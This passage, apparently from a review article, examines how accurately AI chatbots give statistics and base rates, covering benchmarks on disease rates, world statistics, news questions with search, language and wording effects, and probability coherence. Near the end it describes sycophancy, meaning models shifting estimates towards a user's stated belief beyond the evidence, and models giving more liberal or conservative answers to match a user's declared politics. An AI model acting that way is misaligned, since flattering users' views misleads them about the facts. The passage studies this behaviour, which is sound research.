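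The wording of the sentence is a bigger problem. Whether patients are usually White depends on both the size of the White population and its rate of disease. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group of 600 people and 15% of a group of 120. The first group then has 60 patients and the second has 18. A model that favoured the sentence "patients are usually from the first group" would be right, but *Cross-Care* would count this as an error because its true ranking uses the rate within each group. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from confusing two reference classes, the patients and the population.

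Later work has used more natural questions, but the doubts remain. Plečko and colleagues asked models directly about conditions such as diabetes and depression, which is much closer to asking for a base rate, but the models' estimates were still less accurate than the overall average. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* returned to simulation and also compared the simulated depression scores by race. In the real survey, White adults scored 0.755 points higher than Asian adults on the 24-point scale, and none of the models reproduced this gap.

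Real Black adults scored 0.33 points higher on depression than White adults. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini estimated that they scored about 0.2 points higher, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 estimated that they scored lower, by 0.39 and 0.56 points. Subtracting the same number of points from every group's score would correct the models' general overestimate of depression but leave these gaps unchanged.

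## World statistics from memory and from search

Many of the tests so far asked for unpublished rates. Models should do better on figures that official agencies publish every year, such as the share of people in extreme poverty or a country's unemployment rate, because a model may have memorized them and a chatbot with web access can look them up.

### A quiz that people usually fail

Gapminder, a non-profit that promotes a fact-based view of the world, has long tested people with three-option questions about global trends. Roschier's *Rethinking the world by moving from drama to data* (2025) describes a talk by Gapminder's head, Ola Rosling, who said that only 7% of respondents correctly answered that 9% of people live in extreme poverty. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Rosling thinks people choose the most dramatic option.

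In *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling put 365 of these questions to chatbots. They asked each question in 108 ways, for a total of 39,420 answers per model. One question is what share of the world's waste North America generates, with options of around 14%, 28% and 42%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly chose 14% when asked to explain its answer in three steps, but 42% when asked to write the answer for a museum poster.

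Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, graded the answers as correct, wrong, very wrong or indecisive. The score is the share of correct answers after removing the indecisive ones, so the score favours a model that avoids hard questions. For example, a model that gives 50 correct, 30 wrong and 20 indecisive answers scores 62.5% rather than 50%.

*Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)* by moyartumanley, a student project based on Gapminder's data, found that every model it tested beat random guessing and seemed to be right at least half the time. OpenAI's o3 did best. Newer models were not always better. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

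The models' lead over people is less impressive than it looks, because the questions are ones "that humans are generally wrong about", according to the code for Gapminder's results chart, *aiwb svg* (2024). Still, if the models simply repeated popular misconceptions, they would also score below 33%, and they do not.

A three-option question is also much easier than stating a number. A model that thinks North America generates 20% of the world's waste will choose "around 14%" because it is the closest option, and will get full marks for an estimate that is 43% too high. Guessing helps too. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

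expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to knowing only a quarter of the answers, and a score of 80% to knowing 70%.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots the same questions about the day's news with and without five answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Not all the questions were about statistics, but someone who wants a figure for an argument is usually in the second situation, without a list to choose from.

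### Eleven statistics for every country

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked for the numbers themselves. They took 11 World Bank statistics, including unemployment, access to electricity and the share of women in parliament, and asked 20 models from 2023 for each country's figure. This came to 2,225 questions per model. They measured error relative to the larger of the two figures:

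error = |model's figure − true figure| / larger of the two

If the true rate is 10%, answers of 5% and 20% both have an error of 0.5.

| Countries | Average error | Low answer for a true 10% | High answer for a true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 | 5.4% | 18.6% |

The last two columns show what an error of that size would mean for a single rate. The average error for Sub-Saharan Africa is about 1.5 times the average for North America. The World Bank's North America region contains only Bermuda, Canada and the United States, but its Europe and Central Asia region has dozens of countries and almost the same average error. Errors were also larger for poor countries (0.480) than for rich ones (0.346).

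Models probably learn less about poor countries because people write less about them, at least in the languages that dominate training text. But the error measure may exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If the true figure is 15 tonnes and the model answers 14, the error is only 0.07, although the answer is ten times as far off in tonnes. Electricity access is also easy to guess in rich countries, where nearly everyone has it. For maternal mortality, the measure instead exaggerates errors for rich countries, because their rates are tiny.

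Even the best model had an average error of 0.19 across the 11 statistics. Errors varied greatly by subject and were as low as 0.036 for population and 0.058 for access to electricity. Both change slowly and appear in many reference works.

Some answers named a source, though the researchers had asked only for a number. Of these answers, 650 mentioned the World Bank, whose data the researchers had. Those 650 had an average error of 0.465, so naming a source did not indicate accuracy. One answer was wrong for the year it cited but within 4% of the following year's figure. Another was off by a factor of almost exactly ten. When the researchers compared all the answers with data from different years, 13 of the 20 models came closest to the figures for 2021.

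The models tested in *WorldBench* are now very old, but researchers could easily repeat the test on current models because the World Bank updates its data every year. A more recent experiment with numerical answers had better results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' estimates with a survey in 125 countries that asked people how many people in their country would give money to fight climate change. The best model, a version of Claude, was off by 4.6 percentage points on average. Statistical models trained on other countries' data were off by 4.7 to 4.8 points. The survey dates from 2021 and 2022, so some of the results may have been in Claude's training data.

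*WorldBench* also tested one Cohere model with and without web search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and almost eliminated the gap in error between rich and poor countries. Search had not raised GPT-4.1's score in the test on 11 American survey tasks, but the narrow rates in those tasks are much harder to find online than a country's unemployment rate.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

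In their main audit, Suzgun and colleagues tested search on facts too recent for the models to have memorized. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they wrote 150 five-option questions a day from that day's BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a date or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

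Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. On the English questions, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got more than half of these questions right without search, because many stories were about familiar subjects and the chatbots could guess from the answer options.

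Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right source. The chatbot decides what to search for and which results to use, so the search engine did not cause all of the failures to find the right source.

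The 32.7% matters most for base rates because it includes figures with the wrong reference class. Chatbots gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, and counted only the men in a cricket competition that also included women. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant seafarers who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

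The audit counts that answer as an error because it disagrees with the article, but this does not show that 7% is the better figure. The two sources may cover different kinds of seafarers or different years. For someone in an argument, the more serious problem is that the chatbot gave one of two published figures without mentioning the other.

The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the stories themselves, since the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would see.

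Answers with links were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and came third.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a later test of newer chatbots and ranks them very differently. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. ChatGPT did best, with errors in about 9% of its answers, and Grok did worst, with 43%. Both the products and the method had changed between the two tests. Counting answers with any error penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error. Neither ranking is a safe guide to which chatbot to trust for a statistic.

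Researchers who test chatbots automatically may also get different answers from the ones ordinary users see. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found dozens of errors in chatbots' answers about online rumours. OpenAI and Google both objected that the charity had used a channel meant for developers, and Google added that its website gave correct answers about the same claims. The February audit also used developer channels, but with each company's own search turned on.

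### A false detail in the question

Suzgun and colleagues then introduced a mistake into some of the English questions by changing one detail in each. One story reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation". The options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer", and the researchers counted abstaining as correct.

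The four chatbots in this test answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 19% and 70% when each answered 100 altered questions.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The fall in accuracy probably overstates the danger for some chatbots. Claude often detected the mistake but still chose a wrong option. In a real conversation, it could have replied that the figure was 53% but came from a different organization. That would have been the most useful answer, but the multiple-choice format didn't allow it. The format explains less of GPT-5's result, since GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases.

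The researchers wrote the altered questions specifically to mislead, and they describe the results as suggestive rather than as a measure of everyday performance. But people do misremember who produced a statistic or whom it covers. Someone who asks "What share of American adults did the Census Bureau find were poor in 2021?" while thinking of a figure for children may get the children's rate back with the wrong label. (The altered details in this test were factual slips, and politically loaded premises may have different effects.)

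### Asking for official figures

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested whether ChatGPT could copy a table from an IMF publication. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, warn that chatbots often give "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". According to Conversable Economist's blog post about their paper, also titled *StatGPT* (2026), they asked for the economic growth rates of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2018 to 2025, and named the latest *World Economic Outlook* as the source. The post does not specify the version of ChatGPT.

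| How they asked | Number of requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| With the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each full table contains 56 growth rates. The percentages must refer to individual figures rather than whole tables, because 34% of ten tables would be 3.4. The 17% figure is the best guide to what someone who asks once will get, since the model can repeat its earlier answers within a conversation.

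Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest when ChatGPT had the publication. It may have had trouble reading tables in a long document, but five requests are too few to show that loading the publication reduced accuracy. The test was also strict. Statistical agencies revise growth rates, and a figure from the previous edition would count as wrong even if it differed by only 0.1 points, which would rarely matter in an argument. The scores show that ChatGPT reproduced the published figures poorly, but they do not show how misleading its figures were because they do not separate near misses from large errors.

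Two other tests had similar results. The Market Research Society tested AI search tools on statistical data in 2025 and found them mostly inaccurate, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, an American research organization, tested models on public data about education and work. The models explained terms well and could broadly describe where to find data, but did much worse when asked for a specific figure, such as enrolment at a particular school.

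This is difficult partly because a simple request can have many answers. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) gives the example of someone who wants growth and inflation figures for the G7. Tebrake lists 20 possible sources, from national statistical offices to commercial websites, and several measures, including consumer spending, gross domestic product and gross domestic income. A search engine can return any of them.

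The IMF's remedy, also called StatGPT, has the model write a query to an official database instead of producing the number itself. Google has built something similar on Data Commons, its collection of public statistics. Google Research's *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* describes a version in which the model adds a question next to each statistic it writes. The system sends the question to Data Commons and gives the user the official figure with a link. The model does not revise the rest of its answer to fit the new figure, so if it drafts "10%, or one child in ten" and the database returns 13.4%, the user could read "13.4%, or one child in ten". Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* announced a later tool that lets an AI system query the collection directly while it works.

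When no table contains the right rate, an assistant that can run code may be able to calculate it. In the research firm Mathematica's tests, described in *Trusting your LLM*, models made large errors when they could only reason about a dataset and did far better when they could open it and run code. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal question right, but not every population estimate.

### A working link to the wrong poverty rate

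Querying a database prevents invented numbers, but someone still has to choose the right data series. For example, the Census Bureau's figures support opposite answers to the question of how child poverty in the United States has changed since 2021.

| Measure | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 15.3% | 13.4% | Down 1.9 points |
| Supplemental | 5.2% | 13.4% | Up 8.2 points |

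From 2020 to 2025, the official US child poverty rate fell from 16.0% to 13.4%, while the supplemental rate rose from 9.7% to 13.4%. The two measures disagree even though this comparison avoids starting in 2021, when the enlarged Child Tax Credit made the supplemental rate unusually low. A chatbot could therefore answer that child poverty rose or that it fell, with a working link for every number.

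Suppose a user asks only what share of American children are poor, and the chatbot answers 5.2% with a link to the Census Bureau's 2022 announcement. The page is real and contains that number, but the number is for 2021, and the current rate is more than twice as high. If the user had asked for the official rate in 2021, the year would be right but the definition would be wrong, and the answer would be off by 10.1 points. A chatbot can also get the population wrong. If it gives 15.4% as the supplemental child poverty rate for 2025, it has the right year and definition, but that is the rate for people aged 65 and over.

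Someone can catch most of these errors in a few minutes:

1. Before looking at the source, write down the property, population, place and year that the argument is about. Here that might be poverty by the supplemental measure among children in the United States in 2025.
2. Open the link and find the number. If it isn't there, treat the figure as having no source.
3. Read the title, column headings and notes of the table, and compare them with what you wrote down. A news article often leaves out the definition, so follow its link to the original data.
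4. Look on the agency's website for a newer release or a correction. The Census Bureau's original supplemental rates for 2021, for example, predate its 2026 correction.
5. For a trend or a comparison between groups, take both figures from the same series, and check whether another standard measure gives the opposite result.
6. Turn the percentage into a number of people and ask whether it is plausible.

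The last step would have caught an error in a 2024 example from the University of Maryland. The chatbot Pi said that 18% of Americans were homeless, which would be about 60 million people. The writer didn't believe this and looked up the housing department's count, which was about 650,000 for one night in 2023, or 0.2% of the population. A rate of 18 per 10,000 would have been nearly right, so Pi may have given a rate per 10,000 as a percentage. This step can't replace the other five because a plausible figure for the wrong year, such as 5.2% for child poverty, would pass it.

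## How the wording and language of a question change the answer

Users who follow a link can find out that a figure is for the wrong year or population. They will find it much harder to notice that a chatbot would have given a different figure if they had asked in another language or used another name for the same people, because each user sees only one version of the answer.

### Airstrikes in four languages

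Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested the effect of language with questions about deaths in airstrikes, which the two sides of a war often read about in different languages. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from a database of violent events that draws largely on international news reports. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. For example, one asked how many people died in the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014.

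The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the targeted group's language, for 10,000 answers in total. GPT-3.5 also translated the questions, and the answers back into English. To get exact numbers, the researchers told the model it was an expert in quantitative military history. They read the answers and recorded the death tolls by hand, and native speakers checked a sample of the questions and answers.

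| Attacker's language | Targeted group's language | Gap in death tolls | Evasive answers, attacker's language | Evasive answers, targeted group's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Arabic | 34% ± 11 | 50 | 7 |
| Turkish | Kurdish | 33% ± 12 | 52 | 0 |

In both conflicts, the average death toll was lower in the attacker's language. The researchers calculated the gap for each airstrike and then averaged the results:

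gap = (toll in targeted group's language − toll in attacker's language) / mean of the two tolls

The 34% gap is a percentage of the mean of the Arabic and Hebrew figures, so it corresponds to, say, 10 deaths in Arabic and 7.1 in Hebrew, which is 29% lower. The "± 11" is one standard error, so a gap from about 12% to 56%, two standard errors either side, would be compatible with the data. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) had reported a gap of 27% ± 11 in a preprint with the same title, and the 7-point difference is small compared with that uncertainty.

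The gap excludes evasive answers, which denied that the attack had happened or described a different one. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the gap above 50%, but a denial misleads the user about whether there was an attack, which is not really the same as estimating that nobody died.

### Famous attacks and missing reports

Steinert and Kazenwadel propose two causes. The first is that news media in the attacker's language report fewer of these deaths. When they searched a news archive for Turkish reports on the 50 Turkish airstrikes, they found a death toll for only one. A model with so little to learn from may deny the attack or describe a better-known event. Many of the Turkish answers mentioned 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, a detail that seems to come from a 2021 incident in which Kurdish militants killed 13 Turkish captives.

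The second possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 did not connect individual attacks with their death tolls. It may have given the toll of a more famous attack, or a running total for a whole war. Famous attacks tend to be deadly, and each side's media focus mostly on deaths on its own side, so this error would produce higher numbers in the targeted group's language.

The study makes two other explanations for the gap unlikely. One is that the model gives higher tolls in languages with more text. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, and the model gave higher tolls in both Arabic and Kurdish. The other is that the model repeated exaggerated figures from the Arabic press. The tolls in the Arabic reports that the researchers found matched the database, and GPT-3.5 gave higher tolls than the Arabic press whether asked in Arabic or Hebrew. The lower Hebrew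 figures were therefore probably closer to the recorded deaths, so the gap does not prove that the model minimized deaths in Hebrew.

The researchers could not compare news coverage between the languages in either pair because the archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources. They also could not check how much the model had learned from social media, where accounts may be more partisan than in newspapers.

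### Newer models in several languages

GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current chatbots. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten airstrikes from each conflict and found gaps in the same direction, with fewer denials and fewer exact numbers. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full test on current models. The closest follow-up is Ram's exploratory audit, *The Bias in the Machine*, which compared three major chatbots' accounts of the Israel–Gaza conflict in Hebrew, Arabic and English. The accounts differed notably in how they presented facts and assigned responsibility. The audit varied the user's location along with the language, so it cannot separate their effects.

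Other research suggests that language matters much less for some models than for others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, and Mistral on only 50%. These were yes-or-no answers, which should be easier to keep constant than numerical estimates. On health questions, *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) noted that quantities and dates in English answers often differed from those in other languages, but it did not check which were right.

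Web search could narrow such gaps by giving every user access to the same reports, but the model still has to choose among them. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models pairs of contradictory documents in different languages. The small Gemma 3 4B consistently preferred the Chinese document in 172 cases and the Russian one in 22. If a larger model had a similar preference, two people searching the same web could still get the figure that one language's press favours.

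### Loaded terms and political stance

Even within one language, people on opposite sides of a dispute use different words. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure how this affects the political stance of ten models. The test covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country. The models answered either on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or in up to 50 words of free text, which three of the ten models rated on a five-point scale.

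In one part of the test, each question had two versions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, changing the terms moved the answer by 0.74 points towards the side that uses them. Sometimes the shift reversed which side a model supported.

| Answer format | Reversals, seven open-weight models | Reversals, three closed models |
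|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Average of both | 16.9% | 4.2% |

The average for closed models combines very different rates. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text rate for open-weight models is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI model rated the answers.

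Some of these shifts may be reasonable. One question is whether Britain should give military help to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other version uses "the Kiev regime" and "special military operation" instead. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and someone who accepts it has a reason to favour sending help. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms can carry different assumptions, and they describe their result as sensitivity to loaded wording, which doesn't imply that the two versions are equivalent.

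Loaded premises produced an average difference of 1.14 points, but this number is harder to interpret because a model can agree with statements from both sides without being inconsistent. In the multiple-choice version, one statement on immigration is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and a statement from the other side is that immigration lowers wages. Both could be true, but a model that agreed with both would get a pro-immigration score for the first and an anti-immigration score for the second. The open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, and these accounted for 38% of their multiple-choice gap.

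The researchers also kept the question the same and added a short description of the user. Models gave more liberal answers to a user who claimed to be liberal and more conservative ones to a user who claimed to be conservative. The two sets of answers differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models they tested this way, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

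The researchers used small, cheap versions of all three closed models and turned off their reasoning, which may have affected the results. In a related experiment, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same choice in terms of either gains or losses. For two of the six models, the share of safe choices differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the two wordings, even after the models had read additional information. None of the six reasoned before answering, and the paper cites another 2026 study in which this kind of wording had little effect on reasoning models.

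### From stance to numbers

POLI-SHIFT measures stance, which can move without any change in the underlying figures. A model could estimate that immigration lowers some workers' wages by 2% in both conversations, then call the effect serious in one and minor in the other. Points on an agreement scale also cannot be converted into percentage points. A shift of 0.74 covers a little under a fifth of the scale's four-point span, but this does not mean that a model's estimate of a crime rate would shift by a fifth.

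Loaded wording could still affect the figures in an answer by changing which studies the model cites. One of the free-text questions asks how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers, and the obvious way to answer is to cite studies that found those effects. The opposing question asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, which calls for different studies. Each user might get accurate numbers but a misleading impression of the evidence as a whole.

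To measure directly how wording affects base rate estimates, researchers could take POLI-SHIFT's matched terms and ask for a percentage, such as the share of US residents who are "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". They would need to repeat each version many times, because a model's answers to identical questions also vary. They would also have to define the group, because some people count asylum seekers awaiting a decision as illegal immigrants and others do not. Without a definition, a model could reasonably give different rates for the two terms.

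The nearest existing experiments use arithmetic. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models simple numerical comparisons in which the right answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that wording could push their errors in a particular direction. If wording can do this when the question contains all the numbers, it probably sometimes affects estimates that a model has to infer. However, the models tested are old, and errors in choosing between "more" and "less" do not show how large an error in a percentage would be.

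### When a different answer is the right one

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in wording that leaves the quantity asked about the same. Calling a model's answers inconsistent therefore requires checking that both questions ask for the same quantity.

| First wording | Second wording | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Children who are poor by the official measure | Children who are poor after taxes and benefits | The rate should change, because the definition is different |
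| Adults with depression | Adults with a diagnosis of depression | The rate should change, because many people with depression have no diagnosis |
| The share of prisoners who are men | The share of men who are prisoners | The rate should change enormously, because the denominator is different |
| Voters who support a law | Voters who oppose it | The rates should usually add up to less than 100%, because some voters are undecided |
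| Adults who smoke | Adults who don't smoke | The rates should add up to exactly 100% |
| A question in Hebrew | The same question in Arabic | The rate should stay the same |

Everyday words often hide the first four kinds of difference. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who are not looking for work, so a rate of 4% does not mean that 96% of adults have jobs. A model that gave 4% for "unemployed" and 60% for "employed" could be right about both.

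Vague questions are harder to judge because the model has to choose a definition. If someone asks how many children are poor, the model may infer the definition from the rest of the message. A user who has just mentioned tax credits probably wants a measure that includes them, so the supplemental poverty rate is a sensible choice. But the model should state the definition along with the number, because another user who asks the same question without mentioning tax credits may get the official rate and conclude that one of the answers must be false.

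### One place with two names

Some of the best evidence that wording changes current models' estimates comes from population counts. The US Census Bureau divides the country into tracts, and each tract into one or more block groups. Some tracts contain only one block group, in which case both names refer to the same area and residents.

Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4) to estimate the populations of 300 census tracts in and around Chicago. Sixty of these tracts had only one block group, so the tract and the block group were the same area. Each question included the area's census code, a description, a point inside it and its land area. The models' population estimates for the same area were 17% to 29% lower when the question called it a block group instead of a tract.

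This matters for base rates because population is often the denominator. Suppose an area had 20 burglaries last year. With an estimated population of 2,000, the rate is 10 per 1,000 residents. If changing only the area's name lowers the estimate by 25%, the rate rises to 13.3 per 1,000.

The models were probably using the name as a clue to population. Most block groups are smaller than most tracts, so a model with little information about an area can reduce its average error by moving its estimate towards the typical size for that kind of area. When the populations of block groups differed tenfold, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates differed about fourfold and those of xAI's Grok 4.7 differed 2.2-fold. People similarly overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Shah and colleagues found that the models' adjustment was not excessive given how little information they had, so each answer was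 a defensible guess on its own, although the two could not both be right.

The same habit can produce estimates for the parts of a population that don't add up to the estimate for the whole. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives the example of a model that reports 100 Black men, 102 other men and 300 men in total. In a smaller sample of 30 tracts, Shah and colleagues added up each model's block-group estimates and compared the sum with the model's own estimate for the tract. The median difference was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7, while random variation between repeated answers would explain a difference of only about 5% or 6%. Setting GPT-6.1 Sol to reason for longer did not reduce the difference.

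Asking for a tract and all its block groups in a single question made the block-group estimates add up to the tract estimate, but usually made them less accurate. It worked better to ask separately and average the tract estimate with the sum of the block-group estimates, which improved the tract estimates for every model tested. Someone who wants a national rate could try the same method with age groups, asking for the rate in each and combining the answers, although nobody has shown that the benefit extends to prevalence.

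### Do the rates for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%?

The simplest test of wording is to ask how common something is and, in a separate conversation, how common its absence is. (In the same conversation, a model can just subtract its first answer from 100.) The true rates must add up to 100%, so this test needs no ground truth:

discrepancy = rate for the property + rate for its absence − 100

The share of people who have a condition and the share who do not should total 100%. If a model's two answers miss that total, their errors add up to the discrepancy, so at least one answer must be off by half of it or more. For example, if a model answers that 15% of adults have a condition and that 95% do not, the total is 110%, and at least one answer is wrong by five points or more. A total of exactly 100% is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that answered 50% to every question would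 always reach it.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were among the first to check models' estimates against the rules of probability, and found that the models broke them in ways that resembled human errors. Small models still broke these rules two years later. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, simulated networks of people who share their opinions, using a model to give each person's probability that a claim was true. Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 118% on average, rather than 100%. If the excess is divided evenly, the probability of whichever claim the question mentions is about nine percentage points too high. A user who asked such a model how many people are dishonest could get a gloomier picture than one who asked how many are honest.

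Imel and Qi also tested Qwen3-4B and two other small models on cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Switching from "the token is red" to "the token is blue" produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the change from rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. A stable answer across a few rephrasings therefore doesn't rule out this error, because every version may ask about the same outcome.

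The method used to get probabilities from a model also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), probabilities that should have added up to 100% were off by an average of 12.2 points when the larger Qwen3.8-27B stated them, and by 29.3 points when they were taken from the first piece of text in its answer. GPT-4o mini's stated percentages were also more reliable on census questions than those obtained by the other method.

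The strongest models do far better, at least when the prompt contains the relevant information. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump, and asked for probabilities in separate conversations. For every model, the probabilities of all possible outcomes typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. This consistency may not extend to estimates of prevalence, where models have to recall or infer the figures.

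Potash then used a harder test, which checks whether a model's overall probability equals the weighted average of its probabilities for each possible case. For a base rate, this means that if a model estimates that 20% of women and 10% of men have a condition, and half of adults are women, its estimate for all adults should be 15%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent. For every model, the answers that failed this test badly had at least twice the average error of those that passed. A large discrepancy is therefore a useful warning, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong. For Gemini, the overall answer was more often wrong, while for Haiku the weighted average was.

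An obvious fix for a yes-or-no question asked in two opposite wordings is to subtract the second answer from 100 and average the result with the first. This guarantees consistency, and in Imel and Qi's simulations it reduced the error averaged over the two wordings. But by the end of the simulations, it was more accurate than the better wording for only one of the three models. It can also fail completely when the two answers rely on different definitions. For American children in 2021, averaging the official poverty rate of about 15% with the supplemental rate of about 5% gives 10%, which is wrong by either measure.

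## When the asker supplies a belief or a number

The experiments on wording mostly left out the user's expected answer, which real questions often include. Someone in an argument may well write "I'm pretty sure 20% of the kids here have asthma, right?", which gives the chatbot an opinion and a number along with the question. Moving the estimate towards 20% is not necessarily a mistake, because the user may have information about the town that the model lacks.

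### When an opinion counts as evidence

Suppose a model estimates that 10% of children have asthma, and this estimate is worth as much as a sample of 20 children, two of whom have it. If the user is a school nurse who has counted 12 cases among 60 pupils, the combined estimate is (2 + 12)/(20 + 60), or 17.5%, so the model should move most of the way to the nurse's 20%. A user with only a hunch that the rate is 20% has supplied much less evidence. If the hunch is worth a sample of five children, one of whom has asthma, the combined estimate is (2 + 1)/(20 + 5), or 12%. A model that answers 20% to this user has moved ten percentage points when the evidence justified two. The other eight are sycophancy, which means moving further towards the user's view than the user's evidence warrants.

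Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a model's change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the user turns out to be right. Their reason is that an unsupported claim can happen to be true and credible evidence can point to the wrong answer. This makes sycophancy hard to measure. A count of changed answers includes the reasonable changes, and checking the new answers against the truth works only where people agree on the truth.

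### The same belief from a user and a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by giving models the same belief from two different people. They first asked for the probability of an outcome without mentioning anyone's opinion. Then they added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and finally they replaced the name with "I". If neither person gives a reason, the two beliefs carry about the same evidence, so a larger shift in the model's estimate when the belief is the user's suggests sycophancy.

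The researchers measured movement in log odds:

user shift = log(*u*/(1 − *u*)) − log(*t*/(1 − *t*))

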